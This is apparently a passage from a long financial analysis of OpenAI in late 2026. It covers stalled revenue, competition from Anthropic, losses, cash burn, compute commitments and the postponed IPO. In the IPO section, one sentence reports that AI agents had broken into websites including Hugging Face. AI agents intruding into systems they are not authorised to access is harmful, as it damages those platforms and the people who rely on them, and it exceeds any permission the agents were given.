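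| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Astra showed no gain over GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent |
| 18 November | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | Well received, and gained share on OpenRouter |
| November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | Ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra as a coding agent |

Two rivals had undercut or matched OpenAI's best model by the middle of October, when OpenAI's revenue should have been growing by 12% a month. Google's return was a notable change, since 袁 describes it as having long lagged in advanced models. Amazon also released a model, Ergo, but not until December, too late to affect these months.

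A cheaper model may also have held back OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 30, just as revenue stopped rising. A developer who moved a coding job from GPT-6 Astra to Sol could get a similar result for about a fifth of the price, so OpenAI needed about five times as much of that work to earn the same amount. None of the press accounts gives this as a reason for the flat revenue, and OpenAI hasn't published usage by model, so this is a guess. If it is right, demand was stronger than the run rate suggests.

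Safety work may have slowed OpenAI too. According to 袁, the company wrote on 30 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September for safety research, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI didn't quantify the disadvantage.

### The evidence from OpenRouter

Spending shares on OpenRouter support the view that rivals took business from OpenAI. The tracking site 06.ai estimated GPT-6.2 Astra's share at 5.9% in the week to 3 December, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same stage. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 33.4% in its fourth week, a higher share than GPT-6 Astra ever had.

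The comparison between the two OpenAI models favours GPT-6 Astra. Its matching date is about 20 September, three days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, while GPT-6.2 Astra competed with Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and two new Google models from the start. The fall from 23.9% to 5.9% therefore reflects stronger competition as well as any faults in GPT-6.2.

OpenRouter also covers only a small part of OpenAI's business. About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, who don't buy ChatGPT subscriptions through OpenRouter. Workplace subscriptions and developers who buy directly from OpenAI or through a cloud provider aren't covered either. OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most.

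OpenAI's share of spending on OpenRouter could also halve without reducing its revenue there, if total spending doubled. The data is good evidence that some developers preferred other models that autumn, but it can't explain a flat run rate for the whole company.

### Customers who didn't spend more

The Journal's sources also said that neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected. This mostly restates the problem, because revenue can only rise if existing customers spend more or new ones arrive, but it shows that the weakness extended beyond developers comparing models on OpenRouter.

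Subscriber numbers suggest that OpenAI was also gaining fewer new customers. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, and OpenAI was still announcing "more than 100 million" on 2 December. At the third quarter's pace, it would have had about 115 million by then, and OpenAI would probably have announced a larger number.

OpenAI was working on new ways to reach businesses. It put ChatGPT Enterprise on Amazon's cloud marketplace on 9 November, and in early December it announced wider partnerships with Amazon and the business software company Salesforce. On 2 December it reversed a decision to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, now owned by Elon Musk and called Grok Build. Everything except the marketplace listing came after the November figure, so the flat months are little evidence of whether these efforts will work.

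### OpenAI's reply

In the published excerpts of its response to the Journal, OpenAI did not dispute the $50 billion or the missed forecast. According to Landymore, a spokesman said the company was very early in realising the technology's economic potential, that advertising was "scaling rapidly", and that the company was finding significant new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune that it was becoming a more diversified business and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter.

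The enterprise figure covers the months before revenue went flat. Advertising kept growing but was still a small part of the total. It probably added at least $1 billion to the run rate in October and November, so if the total didn't change at all, the run rate of OpenAI's other sales fell by the same amount. A drop that small could easily be due to rounding.

Cybersecurity is harder to judge because OpenAI hasn't said how much its security products earn. It sells them under a programme called Daybreak and is preparing new models for that market. Friar had already named these products among the causes of the third quarter's growth. The argument that the market is young may also be right, but it would apply equally to OpenAI's competitors, the largest of which was still growing.

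### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic's quarterly revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its share-listing documents, and OpenAI's come from press reports of what it told investors. Anthropic's first- and second-quarter figures are calculated from the growth rates Dina gives.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
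| First | $5.7 billion | about $4.7 billion | OpenAI ahead by $1 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | about $11.5 billion | Anthropic ahead by $4.8 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | $17 billion | Anthropic ahead by $7 billion |

OpenAI's revenue had been growing more slowly than Anthropic's, but in the third quarter it grew by almost 50% while Anthropic's grew by about 47%, down from 144% the quarter before. Anthropic's lead in dollars still widened because it was growing from a larger base.

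Little of that lead comes from differences in how the companies book cloud sales. If OpenAI's accounting method lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 8%, that revenue would still be about $15.6 billion.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI widened again in October. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% that month, from $71 billion to $81 billion, according to 袁. OpenAI had needed to grow about 12% a month to reach its year-end target. OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined run rate rose from 38% in August to about 41% at the end of September, then fell back to 38% by the end of October.

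Businesses were still quickly increasing their spending on AI, but with Anthropic, which is the best evidence that OpenAI's problem was not a general lack of demand. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic over $1 million in revenue in the year to September, and about 250 of them brought in over $10 million each. With customers that large, Anthropic can grow a great deal without finding new ones.

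### The share falls of 4 December

Shares in companies that depend on OpenAI fell heavily the day after the Journal's report. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, rose 15% early in Tokyo trading but closed down 7%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's Nikkei 2.7%, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

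In New York, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.37%. The chip makers AMD and Broadcom each lost about 8%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12% an hour before the close. Shares of Oracle, which has a large contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

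Nvidia also contributed to the fall. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced hostile questions from US senators the day before about how some of the company's advanced chips had ended up in China. On 4 December, the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Nvidia's shares fell 7.81%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, presents Nvidia as the main reason for the fall in New York and mentions OpenAI only later.

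The US also reported that employers had cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November. This news is unlikely to have caused the falls in technology shares, because it reduced expectations of higher interest rates, which usually helps those shares. The Associated Press noted that more companies in the S&P 500 index rose than fell that day.

Nobody can say precisely how much of the losses were due to OpenAI and how much to Nvidia. The clearest sign of OpenAI's effect is that shares in SoftBank, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, changed direction within a day. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, according to Forlini. If investors had concluded that demand for AI was drying up, they would probably have sold Anthropic too.

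## Revenue against computing costs and losses

OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter of 2026. It had $10 billion in revenue and a $13.5 billion operating loss, so its operating costs were $23.5 billion. The loss figure, which includes share-based pay, comes from a Financial Times report cited in Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. OpenAI's largest cost is computing, which it mostly rents from other companies under multi-year contracts.

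### Where the money goes

The most detailed figures are for 2025. The technology writer Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited financial documents and published the main costs in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The Financial Times independently verified the documents. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information, gives similar figures for the first quarter of 2026.

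In the table, "cost of revenue" is what OpenAI spends to provide its products, mainly on computing to run its models. Research and development includes training new models and paying researchers. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
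| Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Marketing, sales and administration | $2.0 billion | $7.3 billion | about $2.9 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% | 39% |
| Spent per dollar earned | $3.37 | $2.60 | $2.63 |

The 39% margin was higher than the 33% of the first quarter of 2025 but lower than the 43% for 2025 as a whole. The margin therefore seems to have fallen in early 2026, unless the two sets of documents define the cost of revenue differently. No gross margin for the later quarters had come out by early December.

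OpenAI's spending with Microsoft gives a rough idea of how it divides its computing between training models and running them. OpenAI recorded $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft in 2025, about half of all its costs. Of this, $10.6 billion was for research and development, which Zitron believes was mostly training, and $6 billion was part of the cost of revenue. If he is right, OpenAI spent about $1.75 with Microsoft on developing models for every dollar on running them for users. The split may have been different at other suppliers. Zitron's breakdown also doesn't show whether the $6 billion included a share of sales owed to Microsoft as well as rent for computers.

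The other $8.6 billion of research spending had to cover researchers' pay and any computing OpenAI rented elsewhere for research.

### Which costs rise with sales

The cost of running models rises with use, whether or not sales rise too. When a developer pays for each piece of text a model processes, OpenAI's costs and revenue rise together. Heavier use by people on flat-fee or free plans mostly just raises costs.

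Price cuts reduce the margin further. Suppose a model brings in $100 and costs $61 to run, a gross margin of 39%. If OpenAI cuts the price by 20% and running costs stay the same, the same work brings in $80 and the margin falls to 24%. After an 80% cut, like the one OpenAI made to its smallest model in July, the work would bring in $20 and lose $41. OpenAI had probably found a much cheaper way to run that model, or was willing to lose money on it to win customers.

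Training a model costs the same whether it has a million users or a hundred million. Researchers' pay doesn't depend on sales either, so revenue can outgrow both costs if OpenAI limits spending on the next model. But payments that give a partner a percentage of each sale keep rising with revenue.

If OpenAI's gross margin was still 39% in the third quarter, it spent about $6.1 billion on providing its products and $17.4 billion on everything else. To cover that $17.4 billion at the same margin, it would need roughly $45 billion in quarterly revenue, or $178 billion a year. At a 60% margin, it would need roughly $116 billion a year. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, so it would fall a little short of breaking even that year even if it reached a 60% margin and its other costs stopped growing.

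### The quarterly losses

Press reports give two different losses for the third quarter. Documents seen by the Wall Street Journal show an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding that pay gives the $13.5 billion loss reported by the Financial Times.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss without share-based pay | Spent per dollar earned |
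|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | about $7.0 billion | $2.63 |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $10.1 billion | $2.84 |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $2.35 |

OpenAI's losses grew in every quarter of 2026 up to September because its costs rose by more than its revenue. In the second quarter, costs rose by $4 billion and revenue by $1 billion. In the third, costs rose by $4.5 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion, and OpenAI lost less for each dollar of revenue than it had in the second.

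Share-based pay is a real cost to investors because each new share given to an employee reduces the other shareholders' stake in the company.

### Cash burn

OpenAI burned about $8 billion in cash in 2025 and in February expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), citing people familiar with the company's finances, reported that the forecast had risen to $45 billion for 2026, with another $40 billion expected in 2027. The forecast for 2026 revenue had risen by only about $5 billion since February.

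OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). To reach $45 billion for the year, it would have to burn an average of nearly $14 billion a quarter over the other three. 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, attributes the spending mainly to computing, with further costs from a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device.

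The two-year forecast changed much less. In June, OpenAI still expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, according to 龙, for a total of $82 billion, compared with $85 billion in the December forecasts. OpenAI may simply have moved some of its 2027 spending into 2026. Or it may have lowered the 2027 forecast because it expects more revenue that year, in which case it will burn more than forecast if revenue falls short.

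Cash burn also rose relative to losses during 2026. In the first quarter it was about half the operating loss excluding share-based pay. If the fourth-quarter loss on that basis is similar to the third's, the full-year loss will be about $39 billion, less than the $45 billion OpenAI expects to burn. Buying equipment or paying suppliers in advance would have this effect, because the cash leaves before the accounts record the full cost. OpenAI hasn't explained the change.

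### Compute commitments

A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity in future years. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion through the end of the decade, according to 박. 金融界 describes the same figure as the amount OpenAI plans to spend on computing by 2030, while 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, calls it the expected cost of computing agreements. OpenAI can cut planned spending on its own, but to get out of a contract it may have to pay a penalty or renegotiate with the supplier.

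The best evidence of OpenAI's firm obligations is what it told shareholders about its purchase commitments to cloud providers, which were an estimated $665 billion at the end of 2025 and run to 2030. Most of this was not on its balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes, because payment for a service it has yet to receive is usually not counted as a debt. 龙 argues that OpenAI will have to pay whether or not demand for AI grows as expected.

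OpenAI may not be bound to make all of its planned computing purchases. In February 2026, it told investors that it was aiming to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That is less than the $665 billion it appeared bound to pay over the same period, so either OpenAI could delay or cancel some of the purchases, or the two figures cover different things. Friar, the finance chief, has said that the company keeps its contracts flexible. OpenAI hasn't published how much of the $750 billion is firm and how much is optional.

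The largest estimate, $856 billion in spending from 2026 to 2030, comes from a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. That figure includes infrastructure as well as computing power. The table spreads each figure evenly over those five years.

| Figure | Total | Per year | Compared with a $40 billion run rate | Compared with a $50 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments at the end of 2025 | $665 billion | $133 billion | 3.3 times | 2.7 times |
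| Commitments or plans reported in December 2026 | $750 billion | $150 billion | 3.8 times | 3 times |
| Computing and infrastructure in the July presentation | $856 billion | $171 billion | 4.3 times | 3.4 times |

OpenAI won't pay the same amount each year. If it spends $50 billion on computing in 2026, as Brockman expected, $700 billion of the $750 billion would remain for the next four years, an average of $175 billion a year. The table therefore overstates the burden of the payments now and understates it for later years.

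OpenAI also expects much higher revenue by then. The July presentation forecast $350 billion in 2030 and about $840 billion over the five years, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*. Even if OpenAI met those forecasts, computing and infrastructure would cost slightly more than its revenue, not counting researchers' pay. The company expected to burn $278 billion over those five years.

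That was less than the $305 billion it had forecast in May. Stan says cash burn can fall while computing costs rise because partners finance much of the construction. 鲍 attributes part of the improvement to better sales. Both explanations are plausible. Higher sales make the plan more affordable, but a partner that pays for a data centre will expect OpenAI to repay it through rent.

### The suppliers

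The largest contract that 袁 describes is OpenAI's deal with Oracle, the American software and cloud company, worth about $300 billion. That would be 40% of the $750 billion if OpenAI paid all of it by 2030. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centres and needs OpenAI's payments to recover the money.

Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of computing power in 2025, and Amazon also rents computing power to the company. SoftBank's data centre business is relying on OpenAI contracts for much of its future revenue, according to 鲍. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supply chips or have agreed to do so.

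Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data centre project in Ohio that OpenAI is leasing. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and the guarantee means it can get better terms than it could on its own credit.

Such arrangements let OpenAI expand without paying for every building in advance, but they pass some of the risk to companies that also depend on its growth. 袁, citing Reuters, writes that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record on 4 December as worries about OpenAI's finances grew. Oracle had earlier said it had all the money it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract. But if lenders demand higher interest from Oracle, it will have less reason to take on the next OpenAI project at the same price.

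### How long the cash would last

Reports of how much money OpenAI had at the end of September range from more than $100 billion to more than $130 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported more than $130 billion in cash, according to 박. A person familiar with the finances gave Fortune the same figure, but Forlini says only that the money was "on its balance sheet". The Information reported more than $100 billion in cash, according to 金融界.

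The $130 billion could be OpenAI's total assets, and The Information's figure could be the part it can spend fairly quickly. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had just over $50 billion in total assets, including about $40 billion in cash and securities, of which a little under $25 billion was cash. If cash and securities were still 80% of assets in September, they would make up $104 billion of the $130 billion, which fits The Information's figure. This is a guess, and it conflicts with 박's description of the whole $130 billion as cash. Until OpenAI publishes a balance sheet, $100 billion is the safer figure.

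If OpenAI burns about $14 billion in the fourth quarter and $40 billion in 2027, a starting balance of $100 billion would fall to $46 billion by the end of 2027, and $130 billion would fall to $76 billion. The July presentation suggests that cash burn will then rise. Subtracting the $85 billion now expected for 2026 and 2027 from the presentation's five-year total leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year.

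All of this depends on revenue reaching $105 billion in 2027. Suppose revenue were only $50 billion, which is $55 billion less than planned. If the cost of revenue fell in line with sales at the first quarter's margin, OpenAI would save about $33 billion, and burn would rise from $40 billion to about $62 billion. If OpenAI had already committed to all the capacity and couldn't cut any costs, burn would rise to $95 billion. The table shows when the money would run out in each case without new funding.

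| What happens | Starting with $100 billion | Starting with $130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Burn stays at $40 billion a year after 2027 | Early 2029 | Late 2029 |
| Burn rises to $64 billion a year in 2028 | September 2028 | March 2029 |
| Revenue stays at $50 billion, some costs fall ($62 billion burn a year) | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| Revenue stays at $50 billion, no costs fall ($95 billion burn a year) | November 2027 | March 2028 |

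The bottom row is an extreme case, because OpenAI would almost certainly cut research or renegotiate contracts long before its cash ran out. 鲍 also reports that the money OpenAI raised in March could run out as early as 2028. OpenAI therefore has time to recover from a few poor quarters, but it can't pay for its plans to 2030 without outside money. It was already seeking more from investors in the autumn.

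### Whether buying capacity early is worth the risk

Friar defended the spending at an event on 3 December. She said OpenAI invests in AI to generate revenue that it can use to develop AI further, according to 袁. On this view, OpenAI takes losses to pay for capacity that it must have before it can sell more.

The summer's results are consistent with her argument. In the second quarter, OpenAI's costs grew about 27% and its revenue about 18%. Revenue then rose by almost half in the third quarter, and some of the earlier spending probably paid for the models and computers behind those sales. But this is only one example, and OpenAI also cut prices and released new products at about the same time. The results also don't show how much of the extra capacity OpenAI needed.

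The risk became clearer in October and November, when the run rate stayed at about $50 billion. At that level, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion. If costs stayed at $23.5 billion, the operating loss would fall to $11 billion. If costs rose by another $4.5 billion, as they did in the third quarter, the loss would reach $15.5 billion, the largest of the year.

If OpenAI has rented too many computers, it could use the spare capacity to train models, which might help it later but wouldn't bring in money immediately. It could also rent the capacity to others if its contracts allowed that. But in early December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia chips. OpenAI would be most likely to have spare computers when demand for AI was weak, which is also when other companies would pay least for them.

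OpenAI could also pursue fewer projects. It is paying for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of free users, a business service, a chip and a consumer device, and The Information's report suggested that its rising cash burn might force it to choose between them. Dropping some would save money without breaking any computing contracts, though cutting back on free users could lose it future subscribers and advertising revenue.

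The case for early spending is strongest if most of the commitments are optional, because OpenAI could then slow its spending when sales slow. If most are firm, OpenAI could struggle even while growing. For example, if the commitments were spread evenly at $150 billion a year and revenue doubled from $50 billion to $100 billion, OpenAI would still be $50 billion short before paying salaries.

### Anthropic's smaller operating losses

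Anthropic had $16.96 billion in revenue in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, so it spent about $1.03 for every dollar it earned. OpenAI's loss for that quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding, according to Dina. Anthropic also had positive cash flow of $2.6 billion, 杨 reports.

A likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, many of which pay more as they use more, whereas OpenAI also serves a huge number of people who pay nothing. How the companies record cloud sales doesn't explain the gap, because recording them gross leaves the operating loss unchanged. Anthropic's costs could still rise sharply, because it has also made large computing commitments.

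Anthropic nevertheless reported a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, far more than its operating losses. A net loss can exceed operating losses because it can include changes in the value of investors' rights to receive shares. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a right that converts into shares, and the company's valuation then triples, making the right worth about $3 billion. Accounting rules can require the company to record the $2 billion increase as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money. A company can therefore report a very large net loss because its valuation rose quickly.

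In OpenAI's accounts, the operating loss for 2025 was $20.9 billion. A $41.6 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and similar rights helped raise the net loss to $60.4 billion. The press usually reports a loss of $38.5 billion, which excludes the share that the accounts assigned to other owners. In the first quarter of 2026, similar charges made up about $12.4 billion of a $21.3 billion net loss.

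Anthropic's operating losses since its founding totaled less than $13.5 billion, so at least about $28 billion of its 2025 net loss must have come from outside its operations. Charges like OpenAI's are the most likely explanation, since Anthropic's valuation was also rising fast. Operating losses are the better measure for comparing what the two companies spend to run their businesses.

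## The planned stock market listing and the private funding round

OpenAI's costs are far above its revenue, so it depends on investors. In 2026 it prepared to list its shares on a stock market but kept raising money privately. It announced a draft IPO filing on 8 June. By early December it was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, and it had raised about $11 billion in a private round that originally targeted $30 billion.

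### What a confidential S-1 does

An S-1 is the document a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before an IPO. It describes the business and its risks and includes audited accounts. A company can first submit a draft confidentially, so that it can answer the SEC staff's questions and revise the document before competitors and the press see it. If it drops the IPO, it does not have to publish the draft.

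If OpenAI goes ahead with the listing, it must publish its confidential filing and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, when managers pitch the shares to investors, under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*. KPMG notes that the SEC kept this condition when it loosened other parts of the process. KMK Law adds that a company of OpenAI's size can't offer its shares until the filing is public, although since 2019 the SEC has let all companies sound out large institutions privately.

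Anthropic announced its draft on 1 June, filed its prospectus on 26 October and began trading 24 days later. If OpenAI also filed its prospectus 24 days before trading and listed on 30 June 2027, it could keep its accounts private until 6 June.

### What audited accounts would settle

OpenAI has audited accounts for 2025, but they end before the period that investors are arguing about. A company that lists after mid-February generally has to include audited accounts for the previous year, so a listing in the spring of 2027 would require accounts for 2026. Those accounts would show OpenAI's revenue for the year and explain how the company records sales made through cloud providers. Investors could then compare its run rates with its actual sales without relying on leaks or guessing whether a number was gross or net.

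Auditors don't normally check a run rate, because it isn't an accounting figure. But companies are legally liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so if OpenAI included a run rate in its own, it would have good reason to explain how it calculated the figure. The SEC's staff could also ask about the calculation. According to BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements*, the SEC publishes its letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends and the registration takes effect. Anyone could compare the drafts of the prospectus to see whether OpenAI had changed how it presented its revenue.

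Friar, the finance chief, said in April that OpenAI was already measuring revenue the way a listed company must, according to Fortune (2026). If so, the audited accounts should contain few surprises about recognised revenue. There was still confusion in the autumn over whether the run rate was $50 billion or $70 billion, because neither figure was part of the accounts.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending lighter disclosure rules to more newly listed companies, which would let them provide two years of audited statements instead of three, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026). If the SEC adopts the change in time and OpenAI qualifies, OpenAI's prospectus could leave out audited statements for 2024. Investors would lose little, because the disputed run rates are from 2026.

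### How the listing date moved

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it said about the listing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | OpenAI | Draft submitted; no decision on timing |
| 25 June | New York Times | OpenAI is leaning towards 2027 |
| 13 August | Bloomberg | Run rate above $40 billion as OpenAI prepares to list |
| 19 August | Sarah Friar, to staff | In 2027, or sooner if growth stays fast |
| 12 September | Sam Altman, in Fortune | Not in 2026 |
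| 4 November | Greg Brockman, at a conference | OpenAI expects to be ready in 2027 |
| 1 December | Financial Times | First half of 2027 |

OpenAI never publicly promised to list in 2026. Its brief notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), says the company announced the draft only because it expected the news to leak. It adds that a listing "may be a while" because some of OpenAI's plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

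Investors had still been counting on an early listing. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% after reports of a delay in late June, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October. Shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also slipped, because banks earn large fees from big listings. OpenAI had not yet held any pre-IPO meetings with investors.

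Friar played down the listing to staff in August. She called it "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility on timing, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Brockman's November statement, reported by Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, was more cautious than hers, because a company can be ready to list and still decide to wait.

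EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) presents the December target as a delay, which is true only relative to the hopes of early 2026. Altman had already ruled out a 2026 listing, and Friar's "2027" could have meant any month, so the new target narrowed the range.

### The reasons for the delay

The earliest reason for delaying the IPO was market conditions. Advisers told OpenAI that volatile technology shares could dampen individual investors' enthusiasm, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, was a recent example. It had raised $85 billion in its IPO. Its shares first rose enough to value it at $1.8 trillion, then quickly tumbled, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

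Altman wanted OpenAI to list at a valuation of $1 trillion, 17% above the valuation at which investors bought shares in March, and reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price. Waiting made sense if he expected the market or OpenAI's sales to improve.

Altman gave a different reason in September. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he told Fortune, citing concerns about AI safety. When pressed on the year, he said, "I would say not 2026." *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes this as the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list that year.

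AI agents had recently broken into websites including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the week of the interview, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Altman said OpenAI had to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. "I'm happy to be able to do that as a private company," he added (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

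Altman argues that safety may require decisions that are "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". A company that stops training its best model for a month may lose customers to a rival, and public shareholders could respond by selling their shares. OpenAI did pause some training that September and later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, which is evidence that the business risk Altman described is real.

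But safety can't be the original reason for the delay. Eleven weeks before the interview, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, and Friar gave staff the same year three weeks before it. Anthropic also faced the September alarm, which began with one of its own researchers, and still listed in November. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, published in *Fortune*'s deals newsletter, Garfinkle (2026) accepts that the safety fears are valid but wonders whether apocalyptic fears about the future are easier to discuss than present concerns.

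OpenAI's finances are the most obvious current concern, though its executives have not publicly given them as a reason for not listing that autumn. By the August staff meeting, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue and OpenAI's losses were widening. Investors wanted a clearer view of its finances before a listing, according to CNBC's account of the meeting. An autumn listing would have let investors compare OpenAI's accounts with Anthropic's when the comparison was particularly unfavorable to OpenAI.

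Most likely, market conditions and the price Altman wanted pushed the listing towards 2027 in June, and the safety alarm then ruled out 2026. Weak finances probably made waiting more attractive, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### The staff changes in August

OpenAI was also replacing its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, who had held the job for about eight months. Her departure became public on 13 August, the day of Bloomberg's report, and OpenAI named Dali Rajic as her successor the same day. Earlier that week, a longtime executive had announced plans to leave and start something new.

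Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Hit a $40 Billion Run Rate*, explains the departures by pointing to the week before, when OpenAI let employees and other insiders sell about $7 billion in shares. People who had been staying for the IPO could now cash out without one. This fits the longtime executive better than Dresser, who had only eight months to earn shares. Ehsan himself finds it odd that a revenue chief would leave while revenue was doubling.

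The change matters for a listing because the head of sales helps produce the forecasts that investors use to value the company. Rajic would need several quarters to build a record at OpenAI, and a listing in 2027 would allow more time for that than one in 2026. CNBC reported that some investors were already nervous about the number of executives leaving.

### The private funding round

OpenAI had little trouble raising money in the spring, when it closed its $122 billion round at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. RTTNews reported that it had secured $110 billion of that by late February.

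The next round began when investors approached OpenAI. The Financial Times reported on 15 September that they had discussed investing at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. A day later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, citing demand for Codex and its latest models. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) describes that as roughly double the previous valuation. This is true of the $730 billion pre-money figure, but $1.5 trillion would have been only about 76% more than $852 billion.

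| Stage in 2026 | Amount | Valuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March round | $122 billion | $852 billion | Closed |
| Investors' approach, mid-September | Not reported | About $1.2 trillion | Early talks |
| OpenAI's plan, September | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion | Too little demand |
| Revised plan, 30 October | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | About $11 billion secured |
| Position on 1 December | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Still about $11 billion; deadline extended |

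The original target valuation is $1.5 trillion in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target* but $1.4 trillion in Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The higher number probably comes from the first talks and the lower one from the plan OpenAI took to investors later in September.

The Wall Street Journal reported the reduced target on 30 October. According to Kommersant's Russian summary, *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд* (2026), the Journal attributed the shortfall to investors becoming more cautious and less interested in AI. Technology shares were then falling after weak results from Google, Amazon and Intel. OpenAI told shareholders it would raise the rest within weeks from wealthy individuals and family offices, which manage rich families' money.

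A month later, OpenAI was still looking for investors. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, one financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. One adviser's clients are a small sample, but OpenAI was relying on wealthy individuals like them to fill the round.

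The best-supported total for the money committed is about $11 billion, which the Journal, Bloomberg and the Financial Times all reported and a source confirmed to Reuters. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) describes the money as already transferred to OpenAI, while Faisal describes it as secured in a first close. At a first close, the first investors sign and usually pay, while the company keeps looking for others. The $11 billion is 55% of the reduced target and 37% of the original one.

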